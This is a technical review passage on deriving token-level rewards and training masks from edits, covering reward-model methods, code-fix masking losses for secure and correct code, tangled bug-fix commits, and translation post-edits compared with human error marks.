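
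The 4.7-point gap is less certain than it looks because Xu and colleagues didn't train and judge the baseline themselves. They took its score from the 2023 paper that introduced AlpacaFarm, the simulation they used. Small differences in training or judging could account for part of the gap. PPO did train faster with the token-level reward, reaching its best performance in two hours instead of four.

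*TLCR* reports the opposite result for edited data with one score, which did 0.47 points worse than the ordinary reward model. Its researchers trained all the models themselves, averaged three runs, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers to 80 questions. GPT-4's edits may have made a poor training set for a single score because the two texts in each pair are so similar. A reward model trained only on such pairs never compares two quite different answers, which it has to do during PPO. But the same argument should apply to Xu and colleagues' data, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

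Using the locations of GPT-4's edits raises the MT-Bench score from 4.21 to 4.89, even with fixed rewards. Grading the rewards adds another 0.15. On 805 AlpacaEval questions, GPT-4 preferred the graded version to the fixed one 61% of the time. Both versions use the discriminator's predictions, so the gain from grading shows only that rounding the predictions loses information. This comparison doesn't test the predictions against the original diff labels.

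The gain from 4.21 to 4.89 is the best evidence among these experiments that it helps to tell the model where the errors are, but the comparison also changes other things. The single score comes from a model trained on comparisons of whole texts, while the discriminator learned from a separate label for every token. With the discriminator, PPO also receives feedback throughout each response instead of only at the end. Shuffling the discriminator's rewards within each response would keep the frequent feedback but remove the information about where the errors are.

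Zhou and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because both versions of the reward come from the same reward model. They either gave each token its own reward or added the token rewards into one score. The choice made little difference on dialogue summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 7B model won 72.9% of direct comparisons with ordinary PPO using the summed reward and 72.1% using the token-level reward.

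The token-level reward helped much more on safety. PPO with an ordinary reward model tended to make the model refuse, which is safe but unhelpful. A separate reward model for helpfulness scored the 7B model at −2.65 before training, −12.23 after ordinary PPO, −8.22 with the summed reward and −4.03 with the token-level reward. Since these reward models come from ordinary preference pairs, the result is stronger evidence for token-level credit in general than for deriving it from edits.

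### Tests with right answers

Chen and colleagues tested RLMEC on questions with known answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. ECQA contains commonsense questions, ARC contains science questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The last column covers the mathematics questions in MMLU. The scores are accuracies for a 13B model.

| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
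|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLMEC | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Imitation of the rewritten solutions only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Full RLMEC without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

The imitation term trains the model to produce the rewriter's corrected solution $\tilde y$ from the question alone:

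$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IR}}=-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t}),\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } \tilde y_t \text{ is an added or replacement token}\\ \varphi\gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A Levenshtein comparison with the wrong solution determines which tokens get the full weight $\gamma$, and $\varphi$ reduces the weight of the rest. The rows without token-level supervision presumably omit both these weights and the token-level rewards.

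RLMEC gains an average of 2.9 points over the four tests, of which imitation provides 2.0 and token-level supervision provides 0.4. Token-level supervision raises ECQA by 0.68 points, or about 15 questions, and lowers GSM8K by 0.23, or three questions. Its effect on each of the four tests is smaller than the standard error of a single score. As with the weighted losses, most of the improvement comes from having a corrected text to learn from.

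The full method beats ordinary fine-tuning on both the rewriter's corrections and the model's own correct solutions. The 13B model gains 2.3 points over this baseline on question answering and 1.4 on mathematics. The 7B model gains 1.3 and 0.1.

The 7B model did not benefit from a larger rewriter, averaging 62.12 on question answering with a 7B rewriter and 61.32 with a 13B one. The 13B model did better with the 13B rewriter. Chen and colleagues suggest that a rewriter built from the same model gives more suitable feedback because its probabilities resemble those of the model in training. Yao and colleagues' results with clinical edits fit this explanation, since corrections of a small model's notes did not help a larger model.

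More recent work still uses a reviser's probabilities but doesn't require the edits to be minimal. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question and is told only whether its final answer was right. It then rephrases a right answer or starts again after a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 successful revisions.

In a second stage, the model answers new questions, and a frozen copy of it acts as the reviser. At every position in an answer, the reviser computes probabilities for all possible next tokens, given the finished answer and whether it was correct. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these. The reviser therefore supplies a replacement wherever its probabilities favour a different token, while RLMEC's reward only scores the token the model wrote. He et al. report that the reviser can identify the key tokens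 that need changing, although it was not asked to make a minimal edit.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 49.8 on eight mathematics and programming tests before training, 57.6 after fine-tuning on revisions, and 60.3 after the token-level stage that followed. GRPO with the same training questions reached 53.1. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 41.1 to 50.3 and then to 51.5. The token-level stage added 2.7 and 1.2 points, less than the 7.8 and 9.2 from fine-tuning, but it also roughly halved the length of the answers.

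### Rewards that backfire

Without the imitation term, RLMEC's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 7.35%, about 49 points below the model's accuracy before training. Chen and colleagues say this is because there are too many possible solutions for the model to find the right one from token-level rewards alone.

The form of the penalty may also be part of the problem. RLMEC's printed formula limits the gradient's multiplier but, unlike ordinary PPO, doesn't set it to zero. In the 13B experiments, a fully penalized token keeps a multiplier of at least 0.06 however unlikely the token becomes, so the penalty can become unstable in the same way as FIGA's. Imitation presumably counteracts this by raising the probability of complete, correct solutions.

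When Chen and colleagues ran FIGA, average accuracy on question answering fell from 58.89% to 54.88% for the 7B model and from 64.70% to 55.15% for the 13B model. They give no mathematics results for FIGA. Two of them, Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen, had helped develop FIGA, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the drop. FIGA did better in *TLCR*, where it scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.90 for the fine-tuned model that all the methods started from.

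Token-level rewards can also change how much a model writes, because PPO adds them up. In the TLCR experiments, a model trained without negative rewards wrote longer responses, which earned more positive rewards, and a model trained without positive rewards wrote shorter ones. In both cases the model moved far from its starting point and its text became less predictable.

Zhou and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they used only negative rewards. Gemma-2B gave empty responses 68.5% of the time and Llama2-7B 86% of the time, since an empty response can't contain a penalized token. Positive rewards for the opening tokens prevented this. The negative rewards were still useful, as the version with both kinds won 56% of its comparisons with a version that had only positive rewards.

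Xu and colleagues' method has a related mismatch. The reward model learns from average token rewards, which don't depend directly on length, but PPO uses their sum. If most tokens have small positive rewards, a longer response can get a higher total reward even when its average is no better.

### How accurate are the learned rewards?

Xu and colleagues found that their reward model gave the better of two responses the higher score 85.2% of the time when trained on edited data and 58.2% of the time when trained on the original pairs. They describe the test data only as "the evaluation set", which could mean edited pairs or ordinary ones.

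If the test used pairs edited by Claude-2, the first model had been trained on exactly this task and the second had not. Recognizing Claude-2's edits may also be easier than recognizing quality. In the published examples, Claude-2 often lengthened the response and added explanations, and a reward model could learn to detect these changes. A score of 85.2% on ordinary pairs would be much stronger evidence.

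TLCR's discriminator correctly predicted 81.4% of the held-out token labels. Those labels come from GPT-4's edits, so the result shows that the edits are fairly predictable. The researchers take it as confirmation that the discriminator reflects token-level human preferences, but the edits would also be predictable if GPT-4's preferences were consistent and differed from people's.

Their examples include both kinds of label. When asked who runs the company Mars, the model named the right person but gave the wrong start date, "Since 2008". The discriminator located the error precisely, giving a negative reward to "08" and positive rewards to the correct words that followed. In an answer about samosas, it penalized "samoosa". The researchers call this an apparent spelling error, but it is the usual spelling in South Africa.

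The judge in these experiments is often the same model as the editor or a related one. Claude judged models trained on Claude-2's edits, and GPT-4 judged models trained on its own edits. Higher ratings could therefore come from fewer errors or from a closer match to the editor's style. Style can't explain the whole difference between the columns of the table, because the versions trained with one score per output learned from the same editor. But token-level rewards might teach that style more efficiently.

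*TLCR* includes two checks that depend less on GPT-4. Five people chose the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts, and the graded version received 45% of the votes, compared with 25% for an even split. The ordinary reward model, trained on human preferences, gave the graded version an average score of 4.13, close to the 4.28 it gave the model trained to maximize that score. The fixed version scored 3.04. GPT-4 was given the human-preferred response when it edited, so its edits probably conveyed some human preferences.

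### Teaching the editor to leave text alone

If unnecessary edits produce bad rewards, one remedy is an editor that makes fewer of them. Researchers in grammar correction have worked on this problem because edits are the intended output of their systems. Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *CSRP*, observe that language models fine-tuned to correct Chinese grammar systematically over-correct, changing text that was already acceptable. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) lists a more precise reward based on the minimum edit distance as its next step.

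Tian and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and a reward that explicitly penalizes unnecessary edits. They had already trained it on 5.9 million samples meant to teach it specialized domain knowledge, and on corrections with written explanations of the errors. Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned model by a relative 8%, independent of the gain from the large training set. On a Chinese spelling test, the finished system reached an F1 score of 59.61, 5.20 points above GPT-4.

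GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so this reward can train a model to edit less but can't identify which edits were unnecessary. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates each edit separately. Its model suggests a set of edits to an argument, and classifiers judge whether each one resembles an edit a person would make. The reward combines the proportion of edits that pass with the appropriateness of the argument after applying only those edits.

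A diff doesn't provide this kind of judgement, although a human-like edit can still be a matter of taste. An editor trained in either way could replace GPT-4 or Claude 2 in the first step of the methods above. If unnecessary edits are what limits those methods, a reward model trained on the new editor's edits should do better on tests with right answers, even with fewer labelled tokens.

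## Evidence from code, where a fix can be tested

Code allows a stricter check on an edit than prose does, because running the program's tests shows whether the corrected version works without relying on the editor's judgement. Researchers can also test each part of an edit separately by putting one piece of the original back into the corrected program and running the tests again. If a test fails, the fix needed that change. Otherwise, the change was a matter of taste or affected only things the tests don't check.

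### A fault in one function, a repair in another

The program below adds up the prices in a shopping list. Minus signs mark the lines a developer removed, and plus signs mark the lines that replaced them.

```
  # The price of an item, or 0 if it is not listed
  def find_price(item, prices):
      return prices.get(item)

  def total(items, prices):
-     s = 0
+     result = 0
      for item in items:
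-         s += find_price(item, prices)
-     return s
+         price = find_price(item, prices)
+         if price is not None:
+             result += price
+     return result
```

According to the comment, `find_price` should return 0 for an unlisted item. Instead, it returns None, Python's empty value, and the program crashes when `total` adds None to a number. The developer didn't change `find_price`, but added a check to `total` that skips missing prices. The developer also renamed `s` to `result`.

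A diff marks three lines of the original as changed, but none of them contains the fault. If we undo the renaming, the tests still pass, so we can unmark `s = 0` and `return s`. If we undo the check, the crash returns, so `s += find_price(item, prices)` stays marked, even though that line was correct given what `find_price` should return. Undoing changes can identify edits made only out of preference, but it can't locate a fault in a line the developer never changed.

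Replacing `prices.get(item)` with `prices.get(item, 0)` would also stop the crash, and it would protect any other function that calls `find_price`. Most of the blame belongs to the `prices.get(item)` line under the definition of credit in Zhang's survey. A little may belong to the marked line in `total`, because a model could still have recovered there by adding the check. A training method that also imitates the unchanged code would raise the probability of the faulty line.

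Undoing changes also doesn't show which edits were needed only because of another edit. When a developer adds a required argument to a function, every call to that function has to change too. Restoring any old call breaks the program, even though the old calls were correct when the model wrote them.

### Training on the changed parts of a fix

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained on security fixes from GitHub. Their method, SVEN, leaves the language model's weights alone and learns two short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, one for secure code and one for insecure code. The model receives one of them before the prompt, and this steers what it writes. For a program $x$ with property $c$ (secure or insecure), the loss is

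$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\log P(x_t\mid c)\;-\;w_1\sum_t m_t\log\frac{P(x_t\mid c)}{P(x_t\mid c)+P(x_t\mid \neg c)}\;+\;w_2\sum_t(1-m_t)\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

The probabilities also depend on the preceding code, which the formula leaves out. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for changed tokens and 0 for the rest, and $\neg c$ is the opposite prefix. The first term raises the probability of changed tokens under the matching prefix, and the second lowers it under the opposite one. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's predictions at an unchanged token have moved from those of the original model, so the third term discourages changes to the rest of the code.

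He and Vechev compared several masks. One fix in their data wraps a piece of web content in a function that neutralizes malicious scripts. This fix only adds characters, so a character-level diff marks nothing in the insecure version, while a line-level diff marks the whole changed line. He and Vechev therefore used character-level masks for secure programs and line-level masks for insecure ones. This combination worked better than either kind of mask alone, and marking the whole program worked worst.

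With the mixed masks, the share of programs that were secure rose from 59.1% to 92.3% for CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on ordinary programming problems, with one attempt per problem, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. However, marking the whole program as changed leaves no unchanged tokens, which removes the third term. The comparison of masks therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from applying the security terms only to the changed code.

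*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), a later paper from the same line of work, uses masks without that third term. Removing the masks left one model with 79.9% secure code, while removing the penalty on insecure code left it with 87.0%. For a second model, the figures were 80.3% and 79.0%. The masks therefore mattered more than the penalty for the first model and about as much for the second.

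He and Vechev also tested training on less clean fixes. They had selected 803 pairs of programs by hand, leaving out refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and other edits unrelated to security. Training on a set about 19 times as large, with all the changes from the original commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together), gave worse results on both security and ordinary programming. Removing the unnecessary edits and training again would best separate the two readings of an edit, and this comparison is close to that test. The result favours the repair reading, but the selection also removed whole commits that fixed nothing, such as one that only changed a directory name.

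### Masks in a preference loss

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO). GPT-4o wrote 9,987 pairs of Python programs, each with an insecure version and a version that fixes the weakness "with minimal change". A diff marks 15.6% of the tokens in the insecure programs and 26.1% in the secure ones. With $C_w$ and $C_l$ as the marked tokens in the secure program $y_w$ and the insecure program $y_l$, $U_w$ as the unmarked tokens in the secure program, and $p_t$ as the probability of a token, the loss is

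$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t\in C_w}\log p_t-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t\in C_l}\log p_t-\gamma\Big)-\alpha\sum_{t\in U_w}\log p_t$$

The first part adapts SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a margin $\gamma$. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the unchanged code, weighted by $\alpha = 0.05$. The table gives results for StarCoder2-7B.

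| Version | Programs with a security issue | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Imitation of the secure programs | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| SimPO, no masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Masks, no fine-tuning term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

SimPO is LPO without the masks or the fine-tuning term, so the cleanest test of the masks compares SimPO with a version of LPO that lacks only the fine-tuning term. The masks reduced insecure programs by 24 points but lowered the score on ordinary programming by 10.9 points. The researchers observed that models trained this way can write incoherent code that security analyzers don't flag. Adding the fine-tuning term restored the programming score and kept most of the security gain. It worked less well for Mistral-7B, which solved 37.1% of the programming problems after imitation and 28.7% after LPO.

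The size of the gap is surprising because DPO already cancels the opening that two programs share, even without a mask. DPO left 31.8% of StarCoder2's programs insecure, and neither it nor SimPO changed the rate that imitation had reached. Their updates may have been too weak, as well as directed at the wrong tokens. The same two analyzers were used to guide GPT-4o's revisions of the training data and to measure the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to what those tools detect.

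GPT-4o's edits also contained more than security fixes. One insecure program fetches a web page using an outdated encryption protocol and without checking the site's certificate. GPT-4o corrected both faults but also added error handling that prints a message and returns nothing. The mask marks all of these changes as security-related. After training, some models added error-handling blocks and needlessly complicated code, as the repair reading predicts when a model is rewarded for its editor's habits.

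Three rounds of revision instead of one reduced the share of supposedly secure training programs with a security issue from 12.7% to 9.4%. But the model trained on them wrote insecure programs slightly more often (12.2%) and solved fewer problems (36.5%) than the model trained on programs revised once. The researchers attribute this to over-engineered code.

### Successive versions of a program

*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its edits from debugging. GPT-4o wrote functions with tests and revised the failing ones for up to five rounds, which raised the pass rate from 36.7% to 67.5%. The preferred response is the version that passed, and the rejected one is a randomly chosen earlier version.

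Target-DPO, a method from Wu and colleagues, finds the longest sequence of lines that the preferred and rejected versions of the code contain in the same order, and marks every other line of the rejected version. The loss penalizes only the marked lines but includes every token of the preferred version. To keep out cosmetic edits, Wu and colleagues discarded pairs that differed only in details such as comments, whitespace or variable names. These filters and limits on length reduced about 104,000 samples to 59,302 pairs.

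The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four programming tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder, all the preference losses also include an imitation term.

| Version | CodeQwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| Imitation of the corrected programs | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Preference loss, no masks | 75.5 | 63.1 |
| Target-DPO | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| Target-DPO, also penalizing lines next to the changes | 76.4 | 79.5 |

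Masking scores 6.7 and 18.8 points higher than the unmasked loss, but only about 1.5 points higher than plain imitation, so most of its benefit comes from avoiding the damage the unmasked loss does. Masking only the rejected response also makes the model imitate the unchanged text, as in Lai and colleagues' experiment with a therapy assistant, and this imitation accounts for some of the gain over plain DPO.

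The last row is better evidence that location matters. Wu and colleagues extended the penalty to one or two lines before and after each change, which leaves much of that imitation in place. Penalizing those extra lines, which the correction had kept, lowered the score by 5.8 points on one model and 2.4 on the other. When they also masked the preferred response, the model could no longer write working programs. LPO masks both responses too, but its fine-tuning term keeps the unchanged code in training.

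### Swapping a span and finishing the program

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, used no editor. The model they were training wrote ten programs for each problem, along with tests. They paired correct programs with incorrect ones that had a similar beginning and end, and marked everything between the shared opening and ending. On average, this middle part made up 34% of the correct programs and 28% of the incorrect ones.

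They then gave Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B the shared opening with one of the two middles and let it finish the program. 90.02% of the programs passed with the correct middle and 3.17% with the incorrect one. This test is very close to Zhang's definition of credit, applied to a span instead of a token. The result confirms that the marked spans contain the decisive mistakes, although Zhang and colleagues chose pairs whose middles best separated good programs from bad ones. It doesn't show which tokens inside a span were wrong.

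Focused-DPO doubles the weight of the middle of both responses and drops the shared ending from the rejected one. Each score below is the number of problems solved out of 542 across two tests.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 408 |
| Imitation of the correct programs | 414 |
| Plain DPO | 421 |
| Ending dropped, middle with ordinary weight | 426 |
| Ending dropped, middle with double weight (Focused-DPO) | 432 |
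| Ending dropped, middle with five times the weight | 386 |
| Focused-DPO, with changes located by a diff | 426 |

Doubling the weight of the middle added six problems, and dropping the ending had already added five. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the drop at five times the weight is much larger. The diff, which can pick out smaller changes within the middle, did no better than marking all of it. Extra weight seems to help only in moderation, even when the span is almost certainly where the program went wrong.

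### What a bug-fixing commit contains

The pairs in these experiments are cleaner than most fixes programmers make. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, examined 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each of the 289,904 changed lines, and a label counted if at least three of them agreed.

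| Kind of change | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes to the fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Not part of the fix, but kind disputed | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No agreement on whether it is part of the fix | 8.9% | 14.3% |

A few large commits pull these shares down. In the median commit, 75% of the changed lines in production code contributed to the fix.

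Training methods can filter out most of the documentation and whitespace automatically. Of the remaining lines of production code, about 70% contributed to the fix, 10% did not, and 20% were in dispute. Refactoring is harder to filter. A refactoring detector flagged 23,682 lines, and the annotators agreed that 21.6% of them were part of the bug fix. Filtering out refactoring automatically would therefore discard some of the most useful labels.

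Even people who read the code closely often can't agree on which edits were necessary for a fix. Herbold and colleagues estimated how often annotators mislabel a line by accident and found far more disagreement than such slips would cause. Most of it was about whether a change belonged to the fix or was a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

The 49.2% figure probably also overstates how often a changed line contained the fault. In the shopping-list program, an annotator would correctly label the new check in `total` as contributing to the fix, but the fault is in `find_price`. Knock-on edits also count as contributing if the fix needs them.

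### Different repairs for the same fault

Researchers who build tools to find faulty lines usually judge them against the developer's fix. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) treats the lines that the fix modified or deleted as faulty. Its data come partly from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs whose curators removed unrelated changes from the fixes. If a fix only adds code, the study counts the line after the addition as faulty, much as translation researchers mark the word after an omission. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also counts the line before the addition if it is in the same block of code, because both lines identify the same gap.

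*From Finding to Fixing* (2026) reports that fixes that only add lines account for 20.0% of the tasks in Defects4J and 28.8% in SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects. It also compared successful repairs with one another and found that they modified different lines in 44.7% of cases on Defects4J and 39.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The location of a successful repair therefore depends partly on who makes it, although the locations match more often than they differ.

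*On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) assessed 16 automatic repair tools. One tool correctly fixed a Java bug at a different location from the developer's fix. When the researchers gave another tool, jKali, the locations of the developers' fixes, it failed on bugs it had previously fixed.

Tests can help locate a fault without relying on a single fix. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (2019) tries many small patches throughout a program. A patch that makes a failing test pass suggests that the fault is nearby, even if the patch isn't a proper fix, and one that breaks a passing test suggests that the original code there was right. In the shopping-list program, patches to either function could stop the crash, so this method would keep both as possible locations of the fault, while the diff marks only `total`.

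Another approach is to record which lines the failing tests run. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) evaluates its tools on 310 Python bugs against two lists. The first contains the lines that the fix changed. The second contains the lines that only failing tests run, plus any line that at least 60% of the failing tests run. A training experiment could give extra weight to the lines in each list in turn. If the second list produced a better model from the same pairs of programs, the repair location would be a poor substitute for the error location.

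### From programs to prose

The results from code probably apply best to narrow factual errors, such as a wrong date or dose, where changing a few words turns a bad answer into a good one. They are less informative about answers that lack detail or have the wrong tone, because no small span determines whether those answers are good. Programming scores also depend on whether a program works, so an editor's taste raises them only if it helps the program work, whereas a judge of prose can reward taste directly.

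Unnecessary edits are also harder to filter out of prose than out of code. A program can detect code edits that change only comments, whitespace or layout, but it can't as reliably tell a harmless synonym from a correction. Diffs of prose may therefore contain a larger share of unnecessary edits than the filtered fixes in these experiments, unless the editor follows strict instructions.

An editor could still undo the changes in a text one at a time and have a fact-checker check each version. In the answer about machine learning, changing "two main categories" back to "two categories" would leave the answer correct, so the label on that edit could be removed. In the answer about the Earth's crust, restoring the original last sentence about iron would make the answer inconsistent, so the checker would mark this follow-on edit as necessary.

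## Comparisons of edits with directly marked errors

Directly marked errors help show which edits a text needed, because annotators who only highlight wrong words cannot also polish the rest. They are a partial substitute for the test suite that code can have and prose lacks.

### Correcting and marking in the same study

In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten native German speakers worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Eight were studying translation or interpreting. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more. The corrected and marked sentences came from different parts of the same talks, and their translations had similar automatic quality scores.

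Correctors changed more than twice as many words as markers highlighted. Correctors left 3 of 1,035 sentences (0.29%) unchanged, while markers left 273 of 1,042 (26.20%) unmarked.

One example shows how the extra changes arise. The system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The word "dicker" suits a thick book or a fat person, but a dense forest needs "dichter". The editor wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", which fixes the adjective but also replaces "war" ("was") with a wordier phrase as a matter of taste. That phrase requires a different grammatical case, so "ein" had to become "einen". A diff therefore marks three of the five original words, although only "dicker" was wrong.

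Part of the difference comes from the marking interface, which had no way to report a missing word or wrong word order, so markers may have left some faulty sentences unmarked. When annotators could choose between marking and correcting, their most common policy was to correct sentences that needed insertions or reordering and mark those with wrong words. Missing words explain less of the gap in changed words, because inserting a word leaves the original words unchanged.

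The correctors also missed errors. For example, the system had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the correction kept the mistake. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, where mistakes get passed along. An editor can miss a wrong word that reads smoothly while fixing more obvious problems nearby.

One result that seems to favour edits is that annotators were more consistent when correcting errors than when marking them. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.542 for correcting and 0.201 for marking. When annotators saw the same sentence twice, their agreement with themselves was 0.820 for correcting and 0.522 for marking.

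However, Kreutzer and colleagues computed these figures from the share of words marked or changed in each sentence, not from the words' positions. If one editor changes the first three words of a ten-word sentence and another changes the last three, they agree perfectly by this measure. The result shows that correctors agreed better about how much of a sentence to change, but not that they changed the same words.

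### What location added in training

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the annotations to fine-tune the translation model. For corrections, they trained it to imitate the whole corrected sentence, so the positions of the edits played no part. For marks, they used the model's own output $\hat y$ and minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\delta_t\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}),\qquad \delta_t=\begin{cases}-0.5 & \text{if the annotator marked the token}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

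They also ran two controls. One marked each token with a probability of one half. The other combined the annotations for each sentence into a single score and used it as the weight for every token in that sentence. The table reports TER (the edit rate against an independent translation) and METEOR (a similarity score that also credits some inexact matches).

| Training signal | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
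|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| Corrected sentences | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| Corrected sentences, one fifth of the data | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Marks | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Marks, ignoring marked words instead of penalizing them | 57.5 | 44.0 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, from marks | 57.6 | 43.8 |
| One score per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 44.7 |

Training on marked errors improved TER by 1.2 points, while training on a single score derived from the same marks improved it by 1.0. Knowing which words were wrong therefore accounted for 0.2 points of the TER improvement and 0.4 of the 1.5-point METEOR improvement. Much of the remaining gain may come from training on TED talks, since the model had previously been trained on more general text.

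The printed formula for the single score sets the weight to the share of words the annotator marked, which would reward the worst translations most. Presumably the experiment used the reverse.

Random marks did 0.7 points worse than human marks on TER, but this control changed the number of marks as well as their location. It marked about half of all words, probably far more than the annotators did, so the gap might not reflect a larger effect of location. A fairer control would keep the number of marks in each sentence and move them to random words.

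The model learned about as much from marks as from corrections, although marks supply no replacement words. Three bilingual raters judged 64% of the mark-trained model's translations at least as good as the original model's, compared with 65.2% for the correction-trained model. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, so the row with one fifth of the corrections represents similar effort. The model in that row matches the mark-trained model on METEOR and is half a point worse on TER.

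These marks should be close to the best location labels available, since people made them to show where the errors are, yet they barely outperformed a single score. The experiment used only about 1,000 sentences and an older kind of neural network, so a larger experiment might find more benefit.

### Highlights and post-edits of the same sentences

Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators corrected and marked different sentences, so the words they changed can't be compared directly with the words they marked. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) released *MLQE-PE*, a dataset that made closer comparisons possible. It contains machine translations in 11 language pairs, mostly of Wikipedia sentences. Each translation has quality ratings from at least three translators and a post-edit by an editor who did not see the ratings.

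The amount of editing was often a poor guide to quality. If ratings always fell in proportion to the amount of editing, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.76 for Romanian–English, but only −0.21 for English–Chinese and −0.14 for English–Japanese.

In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing the rusted pubs, because the system misunderstood "bars". The raters gave it 33 out of 100, but its edit rate was only 0.33, since the mistake was a single word. Another translation, about two fighters who battle to a standstill, kept the meaning and scored 73, but its edit rate was 1.00 because the editor rewrote it for fluency. A fixed penalty per changed word would penalize the good translation far more than the bad one.

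For the Eval4NLP competition, Fomicheva and colleagues collected highlights on the Estonian–English and Romanian–English translations in one of the dataset's test sets. Three annotators rated each translation and, unless they considered it perfect, highlighted all and only the words needed to justify the rating. The final labels mark 18% of the words in the Estonian–English translations and 13% in the Romanian–English ones. Labels computed from the post-edits mark 26% and 22%, respectively.

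The comparison is not quite fair, because each post-edit comes from one person, while a word counts as an error in the highlights only if at least two of the three annotators marked it. Excluding words that only one annotator marked could widen the gap.

The published agreement figures limit how much of the gap voting can explain. Suppose each annotator highlights a share $m$ of the words, and $\kappa$ is the agreement between two annotators on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both highlight the same word with probability

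$$m^2+\kappa\,m(1-m)$$

The share that two annotators both highlighted can't exceed the share that the majority highlighted, because any two annotators form a majority. For Romanian–English, $\kappa$ is 0.67 and the majority's share is 0.13, so $m$ is at most about 0.18. That is below the 0.22 from post-edits, so voting can't explain the whole gap. For Estonian–English, $\kappa$ is 0.45 and the limit on $m$ is about 0.29, so voting could explain the whole gap.

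The limit assumes that two annotators never highlight a word without the third, which is unlikely. If the probability of a highlight instead varies across words according to a beta distribution, a single annotator would highlight about 20% of the words in Estonian–English and 14% in Romanian–English. Voting would then account for about two of the eight points in Estonian–English and less than one of the nine in Romanian–English. These estimates are rough because the published kappas are averages over sentences.

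Some of the rest comes from the diff rather than the editor, because the labels mark moved words as errors, as in the sentence about Serbian troops.

### Experts relabel edited translations

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) made the largest of these comparisons in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*. They took 8,000 English–German and 8,000 English–Chinese translations from *MLQE-PE* that already had labels computed from post-edits, plus 1,000 test sentences for each language pair. Eleven translators then marked the errors without seeing the post-edits. Two worked on each sentence, and if their marks conflicted, it went to another two until a pair agreed. The resulting dataset is called HJQE (Human Judgement on Quality Estimation).

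The table shows these results, which come from the training sentences, beside those from Eval4NLP. The last column is the share of words marked divided by the share edited. This ratio is the largest possible proportion of edited words that annotators also marked, reached if the editors changed every marked word.

| Translations | Words labelled wrong from edits | Words marked by annotators | Highest possible share of edited words also marked |
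|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 26% | 18% | 69% |
| Romanian–English | 22% | 13% | 59% |
| English–German | 28.2% | 9.6% | 34% |
| English–Chinese | 54.3% | 16.6% | 31% |

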